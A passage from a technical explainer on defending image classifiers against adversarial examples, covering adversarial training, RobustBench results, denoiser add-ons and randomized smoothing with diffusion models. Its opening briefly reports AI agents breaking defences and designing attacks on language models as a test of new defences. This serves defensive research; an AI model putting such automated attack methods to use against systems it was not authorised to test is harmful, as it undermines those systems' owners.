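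Agents are cheap enough to use routinely, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per attempt on a defence, depending on the model. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered images, but a defence may still be weak even if the agent fails to break it. On the third version of SABRE, for example, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent left accuracy at 88.2%, while Carlini reduced it to zero by removing one line of code.

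These success rates are for models released by mid-2025, and they probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for new defences.

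## Training the classifier on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights rather than the input image. The defender attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014, using the single-step FGSM attack. Madry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and most of the highest-ranked robust classifiers still use some form of their method.

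### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Madry and colleagues minimise the loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label of the image x, ε is the distortion limit, and E is the average over the training images. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. One training step goes as follows:

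1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each image to raise its loss.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

The attack has to start afresh each time, because images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

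If we again ignore the pixel limits, the two-feature classifier with weights (1, 3) gives the input (2, 0) a score of 2, and the decision boundary is 0.632 away. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the attack moves the input to (1.84, −0.47), which scores 0.42, so the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.40. A training step on the attacked input, with the cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 1, adds 0.40 times that input to the weights, which become (1.73, 2.81). The boundary is then 1.05 from the original input. An ordinary training step on the unattacked input would give weights of (1.24, 3) and a distance of only 0.76, because it doesn't reduce the weight on x₂, the feature that the attack changed most.

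### How it differs from denoising

The filter that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 moved the boundary further from the same input than one training step does. But it also moved the boundary much closer to the input (0, 2/3), because it shrinks x₂ whether or not the labels depend on it. In adversarial training, (0, 2/3) would be another training image, and its loss would rise as the boundary came closer.

Training on the two inputs moves the weights in opposite directions. No straight boundary through the origin can be more than 0.632 from both inputs, and the original weights already give a boundary at that distance. A curved boundary might be farther from both, which may be one reason larger networks gain more from adversarial training.

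Putting a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier also creates a new decision boundary, but the defender hasn't moved that boundary away from the images. An attacker can use gradients through both parts to search for the boundary's nearest point to an image. In adversarial training, the defender runs the same search and moves the boundary back wherever the search finds a weakness. This difference disappears if the defender trains the denoiser the same way, as Li and colleagues did with their MNIST auto-encoder.

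### Adaptive attacks since 2018

Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 re-test of nine defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that Madry and colleagues had already run all of its checks for misleading gradients. RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, about three points lower, while the diffusion purifier DiffPure lost almost 29 points from its first published figure.

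AutoAttack also seems reliable for these classifiers. When testers ran further attacks on adversarially trained networks with no added component, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures fell by at most 0.13 points. But AutoAttack can become unreliable when a defender changes how the system turns logits into an answer, as happened with the dummy-class defences.

Croce and colleagues restrict RobustBench to defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. This excludes DiffPure and most other purifiers, so the ranking mainly compares adversarially trained classifiers with one another.

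### The best results in L∞

The table gives the highest robust accuracy published by the end of each year, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. A dash means no new record. The figures up to 2023 and the CIFAR-10 figure for 2024 come from RobustBench.

| Year | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% (87.1%) | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% (89.7%) | 29.2% (62.6%) |
| 2020 | 65.9% (91.1%) | 38.1% (68.5%) |
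| 2021 | 66.6% (92.2%) | – |
| 2022 | – | 47.6% (73.8%) |
| 2023 | 71.1% (93.3%) | 59.7% (78.6%) |
| 2024 | 73.7% (93.7%) | 71.0% (83.9%) |
| 2025 | 75.0% (95.8%) | – |

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

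Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) set that year's record in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. Their largest model, ViT-L/2, has about as many parameters as a WideResNet-70-16, and they trained it with 50 million images from a diffusion model.

The top model on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard is Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million parameters, trained without extra data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion parameters, on about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Smaller models are still improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal,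 which raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 54.88% to 55.53% and its clean accuracy from 74.67% to 76.86%.

Much of the progress comes from training data. Wu and colleagues trained the smaller ViT-B/2 on different mixtures of real and generated images. Compared with using the CIFAR-10 training set alone, a mixture with nine tenths generated images raised robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 56.9% to 73.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. With generated images alone, robust accuracy was 73.6%.

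Diffusion models have therefore improved robustness more by generating training images than by purifying inputs. At the same CIFAR-10 limit, NADD, the best purifier so far, kept only 59.5% accuracy. A classifier trained on generated images also needs no denoising steps when in use.

### Results in L2

The CW attack minimises L2 distortion, so the L∞ figures don't show how much distortion it would need. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 limit of 0.5, Croce and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 first, with 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 86.06% robust accuracy and 97.00% clean accuracy for ViT-L/2. The best robust accuracy from 2019 was 69.24%.

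L2 scores are higher mainly because an L2 limit of 0.5 is much weaker than an L∞ limit of 8/255. An L2 score also applies to only one limit, so a tester who wants to know how much distortion a CW attack needs still has to run a minimum-distance attack on the chosen model.

### From one distance to another

An L∞ result guarantees very little in L2. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 4/255 per value also withstands every L2 distortion of up to 4/255, or about 0.016. Beyond that, an attacker can change fewer pixels by more than 4/255, so any further robustness has to be measured.

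Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet models trained only against L∞ attacks. The table gives the models' accuracy under AutoAttack at limits of 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1. The L1 limit lets an attacker change 75 of an image's colour values from 0 to 1.

| Model | Test image width | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 224 | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B | 224 | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
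| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 224 | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 320 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 336 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Robustness carries over fairly well to L2 at this limit, but much less well to L1. ViT-g/14 appears to be a large improvement, with almost the same accuracy in L2 as in L∞, but part of the gain probably comes from image size. (The table's 336 is the image width in the model's last training stage.) The two ConvNeXt rows are the same model, and enlarging the test images added 9.2 points in L2. An image 320 pixels wide has about twice as many values as one 224 pixels wide, so the same L2 limit allows a change about 30% smaller per value. ViT-g/14 still scores 14 points higher than ConvNeXt does on the enlarged images, which image size is unlikely to explain.

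A defender who expects more than one kind of attack should therefore test robustness under more than one distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ ranking with the CW attack and DeepFool at L2 limits from 0.1 to 2.0, and with EAD in L1.

### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points.

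| Dataset and limit | All matched models | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten, the drop in clean accuracy is about twice as large. These averages include many old models, so they overstate the drop for the best current ones. But the L∞ model of Wu and colleagues, with 95.8% clean accuracy, is still 3.7 points below the best recorded for any CIFAR-10 classifier, and ViT-g/14 is 7.1 points below the best on ImageNet.

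A defender can partly control this trade-off. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its predictions for the original and attacked images differ. Raising the penalty's weight from 2 to 6 lowered ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% throughout, so the heavier penalties brought no benefit for this network.

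### Computation

Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so with ten steps each weight update takes about 11 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training. This extra computation is needed only during training, whereas a diffusion purifier adds computation to every classification.

Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training first on small images with a weak attack, then briefly on larger images with a stronger one. In a test on a ViT-B/16, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels wide cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. Training ViT-g/14 still took 12 times the computation of the previous best model. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

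Many defenders lack the computing power to train at this scale. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, training would take about 43 hours if an epoch is 50,000 images. The same network reached only 72.17% after 2,000 epochs.

### Errors that remain

At an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can still fool ViT-L/2 on more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images that the model normally labels correctly. More computation may not remove all these errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a prediction that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people. It makes little sense to count the classifier's answer as an error if a person sees a different object in the altered image.

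Robust classifiers don't necessarily group images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) supports this with experiments on adversarially trained ImageNet models, including 17 from RobustBench. High robust accuracy means that small changes to an image rarely alter the label, but the network may still rely on different features than a person does.

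### Do small limits describe real attackers?

Many attackers have no reason to keep their changes invisible. The attacks on shopping agents in the previous sections changed pixels by up to 64/255, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. An attacker could also replace part of an image, photograph an object from an odd angle or submit a completely different picture. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy against these attacks.

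Training a classifier against small changes can make it worse at handling other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three L∞-trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. But adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. One L∞-trained model averages 82.8% and its L2-trained counterpart 88.2%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network, though extra training data may account for some of the gain.

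Small limits are still useful as a minimum standard. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails at 8/255 will also fail against the stronger attacker. Changes this small seldom alter what a person sees. The objection is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy as a measure of security in practice, but it does not help denoising defences, because most of them fail even this easier test.

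### Adding a denoiser to a robust classifier

Adding a denoiser to an adversarially trained classifier might stop some of the attacks that still work after training. The most informative tests of this combination come from MeanSparse, which works like a denoiser inside the network. When one of the network's internal values is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. This removes small variations that an attacker could use. RobustBench also lists a network with an added neural ODE block, a layer that passes its input through a differential equation designed to settle into stable states.

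In the table, "attacked together" means the lowest accuracy known for the complete system. The AutoAttack figures for the L2 and ImageNet rows come from Bunzel.

| Addition and base network | Dataset and distance | Base network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
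| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, L∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | ImageNet, L∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Neural ODE block, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, every addition appears to help by 1 to 5 points. Under the stronger attacks, every combination does slightly worse than the base network alone. For the L∞ MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench attributes the lower figures to APGD with BPDA. This is probably because MeanSparse replaces a range of values with their average, which gives a gradient of zero over that range, much as rounding does. The neural ODE block did worst when testers added adversarial examples made on the base network, which has no such block.

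Bunzel names the MeanSparse models as the most robust in each category, but that ranking uses only AutoAttack results. If models are ranked by their lowest known accuracy instead, the plain WideResNet-94-16 leads on CIFAR-10.

Denoisers that clean the image itself have done no better. Neither the compression model CRDR nor ME-Net improved on a robust classifier alone.

A component included in adversarial training from the start has a better chance, because training can correct the weaknesses it introduces. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) trains such a component, which rescales the network's internal values. On CIFAR-10, it raised a small network's accuracy on a combined test of several attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The reported attacks are all standard, and one of them, AutoAttack, also overstated MeanSparse's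 robustness, so an attack designed for this component is needed to measure how much of the gain is real.

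## Denoising with a proven guarantee

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that label, whatever the attack. Denoisers can make this defence much more accurate by removing the defender's own noise rather than the attacker's change.

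### A vote over noisy copies

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used smoothing to train the first ImageNet classifier with a proven guarantee, but their proof gave a smaller distance than the method really achieves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let f be any classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

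g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability at least p_A, and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.2816. The defender usually estimates only p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

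With noise of 0.5 and a p_A of at least 0.9, the guaranteed radius R is 0.5 × 1.2816, or about 0.64. That is twice the mean distortion of 0.32 that the untargeted CW attack needed on an undefended ImageNet network, though the comparison is rough because that network took larger images.

The noise is far larger than either figure. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per value has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the guaranteed radius.

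### The worst possible classifier

When an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows only that f labels a share p_A of the original cloud correctly. The proof therefore looks for the classifier that fits this fact and loses the most votes when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move, its share of correct votes is

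Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

For the worst-case classifier with σ at 0.5 and p_A at 0.9, a change of length 0.3 lowers the share of votes from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as many votes, so a change shorter than 0.64 can't alter the majority.

The two-feature classifier is linear, so the formula should give the exact distance to the boundary. Its score is 2, and noise of 0.5 on each feature produces noise of 0.5 × √10 = 1.58 in the score. The classifier is right on Φ(2/1.58) = 89.7% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.632, the same distance the CW attack found. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's labels unchanged. A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so the vote can differ from the network's own answer and be much harder to change.

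They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change to the input longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares gives the changed input a different label.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
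2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

If the candidate gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.900, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound would be only 0.78 and the radius 0.38. Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise as well as many copies.

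On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image. Returning only a label requires far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. However, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also make the system abstain, even with a change small enough that the theorem rules out a different majority. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a change of 0.6 could lower the winning share from 90% to 53%, and 100 votes are too few to distinguish that reliably from a tie.

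A certificate shows only that the label is stable, not that it is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Tolerating noise is not enough

If a network copes well with random noise, it might seem to need no vote. The √d result of Fawzi and colleagues already suggests otherwise, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put numbers on it. If a linear classifier has an error rate μ under noise σ, its nearest error is at a distance of

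d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This is the smoothing radius again, with 1 − μ in place of p_A. With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54. The classifier is right 99% of the time at about that distance, yet it has an adversarial example more than 20 times closer. To move the nearest error to a distance of 1, the error rate under the same noise would have to fall below 10⁻²³.

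Neural networks follow this formula fairly closely. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 and a typical length of 31.4. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024. The smoothing theorem doesn't protect the network from errors like these, because its guarantee applies only to the majority vote.

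A second theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If the error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is below ½, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. When σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, this distance is about 0.23, regardless of how the classifier was trained.

Ford and colleagues also used noise to check denoising defences that attackers had already broken. They tested JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction, pixel deflection, total-variation minimisation, random resizing and the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) on ImageNet. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The check takes little compute because it needs no attack, but it isn't conclusive. For example, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier resists small changes better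 than an ordinary one but is no more accurate in noise.

### Removing the defender's noise

Most networks classify noisy copies of an image poorly because they were trained on clean images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser D in front of an existing classifier C and takes the vote over C(D(x + ε)). The theorem holds for any classifier f, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together.

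With no denoiser, an ordinary ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. A denoiser trained with the classifier's gradients raised this to 33%, and one trained on substitute classifiers to 31%. The second kind needs no access to the classifier's weights, so Salman and colleagues could also use it to protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

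Their training method resembles that of HGD, which failed completely against white-box attacks. But a denoiser used for smoothing has to undo Gaussian noise that the attacker can't influence, rather than a change the attacker chose after studying the denoiser.

The attacker can still run a CW attack through the denoiser and classifier, averaging over the noise, and may fool many of the noisy copies. Within the certified radius, however, the fooled copies can never become a majority. If the denoiser failed on enough noisy images to change the vote there, the unaltered image would also have received fewer correct votes, and the certified radius would have been smaller. An ordinary denoising defence has no such check, because its accuracy is measured on clean images and not on the images an attacker might find.

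DiffPure labels a single purified image instead of counting votes, so its results come without a certificate.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model that others had already trained. They matched the smoothing noise to a diffusion time with

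σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, so smoothing noise of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 1 on the model's scale. This matches the diffusion timestep where ᾱ is 0.5. The system multiplies the noisy copy by √ᾱ, and the model estimates the clean image from the result.

The model makes this estimate in a single pass. The usual step-by-step process produces sharper images, but it adds noise at each step and then replaces lost detail with new detail that was not in the original. The classifier recognised the blurrier one-pass images more often. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra denoising steps lower accuracy on clean images because they add randomness. A multi-step method that adds no new noise can do better. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%, but needed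 35 passes through the diffusion model for each copy.

Part of diffusion models' advantage comes from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on noise of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the images the model had denoised at that level. The classifier correctly labelled 72.3% when the model had been trained on the full range of noise levels.

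On ImageNet, their system had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. They didn't retrain either network. The table gives the system's certified accuracy at each noise level, based on 10,000 copies per image.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
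| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ even when the vote is unanimous, and that limit is 0.8 for noise of 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The classifier alone gets 88.6% of ordinary validation images right, while the smoothed system gets only 60.0% right at the strongest noise.

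### Certified accuracy since 2019

Papers usually report results from the best noise level for each radius, so a single row can describe several systems. The table does the same for ImageNet, except in the last row, which describes a single system that chooses the noise level for each image.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
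| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier trained on the worst noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Diffusion, noise chosen per image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

At a radius of 3, the 2022 system was about ten points behind the best earlier method, which used classifiers trained specially for smoothing. Under strong noise, a diffusion model sometimes turns the image into an object of another class, and the classifier votes for that class.

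Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, trained the classifier further on denoised images, but left out those it no longer classified correctly, because including them would teach it to mislabel images. The fine-tuning updated only 1% of the classifier's parameters, but raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

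Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, took nearly the opposite approach. They searched for the noise that led the denoiser and classifier to the worst mistake, and trained the classifier on the result. Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 images, so each could be off by up to about ten points. In the same test, a classifier trained on randomly chosen noise scored 68%, 59%, 49%, 39% and 22%. The new training scored one to seven points higher, and some of that gain may be chance.

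On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5% in 2022, when a diffusion model was combined with a fine-tuned classifier. The best adversarially trained classifier has 86.06% accuracy at the same radius, but that figure was measured against existing attacks and a better attack could lower it. The 65.5% is a guaranteed minimum against any attack within the radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error, so the true gap is probably smaller than 20 points.

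### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images tolerate much more noise than others, so using a single noise level gives some of them a smaller certified radius than they could have. The defender can't simply choose the level from the submitted image, because an attacker might change that choice, as with the entropy-based filter. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) proved that the certificate still holds if the noise level stays constant throughout the certified region. They smooth a second network that picks the level, certify its choice, and use the smaller of its radius and the classifier's. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

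On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' system beat the best earlier method for choosing noise per image by 9% to 17% in relative terms (60.6% against 55.8%, for example) at three radii from 0.5 to 1.5. In the same test, a plain diffusion system with noise fixed at 0.5 did better at all three radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but it certified nothing at a radius of 2, where the new system reached 17.0%. Choosing the noise per image therefore lets one system cover a wider range of radii, but loses some accuracy at the smaller ones.

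### What a small L2 radius allows

An L2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Larger images tolerate stronger noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so the certifiable radius can grow with resolution.

The guarantee is much weaker against L∞ attacks. A change of ε to each of d values has an L2 length of ε√d. For an ImageNet image √d is 388, so covering the usual L∞ limit of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. A radius of 0.64 covers L∞ changes of only 0.4/255. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certifies about 9% of images at 1.75, whereas the best adversarially trained classifier keeps 75% accuracy under attacks at the 8/255 limit. Better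 estimates of the vote won't close this gap, because the vote shares alone can't rule out a changed label beyond the L2 radius, and the corners of the L∞ region lie far outside it.

The certificates are also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, at most about one in 1,000 would be expected to give too large a radius. A defender can raise the confidence with only a small reduction in radius, but processing the copies is still slow. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 copies a second, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

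### Faster certificates and certificates without sampling

Two methods reduce the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote in one pass, then adjusts the prediction downwards using a set of images with known votes. It certifies nearly as many images as full sampling. Such adjustments generally rely on new images resembling the ones used to set them, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues' procedure doesn't need. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near each image and calculates most of the noise's effect directly, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

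Another kind of certificate uses no noise. If changing an image by a distance d never changes the network's score by more than K × d, the label is safe within a distance of the score divided by K. For the two-feature classifier, the score is 2 and K is √10, so the guaranteed distance is again 2/√10 = 0.632. In a deep network, multiplying the K values of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

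*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 by building the network from operations that don't enlarge distances, such as rotations and shifts. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. They improve certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to eight points over earlier ones. Each certificate takes a single pass and has no chance of sampling error.

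Putting an ordinary denoiser in front of such a network would weaken its certificate, because the denoiser's K multiplies the network's, and a denoiser that sends every image to the nearest class has a large K.
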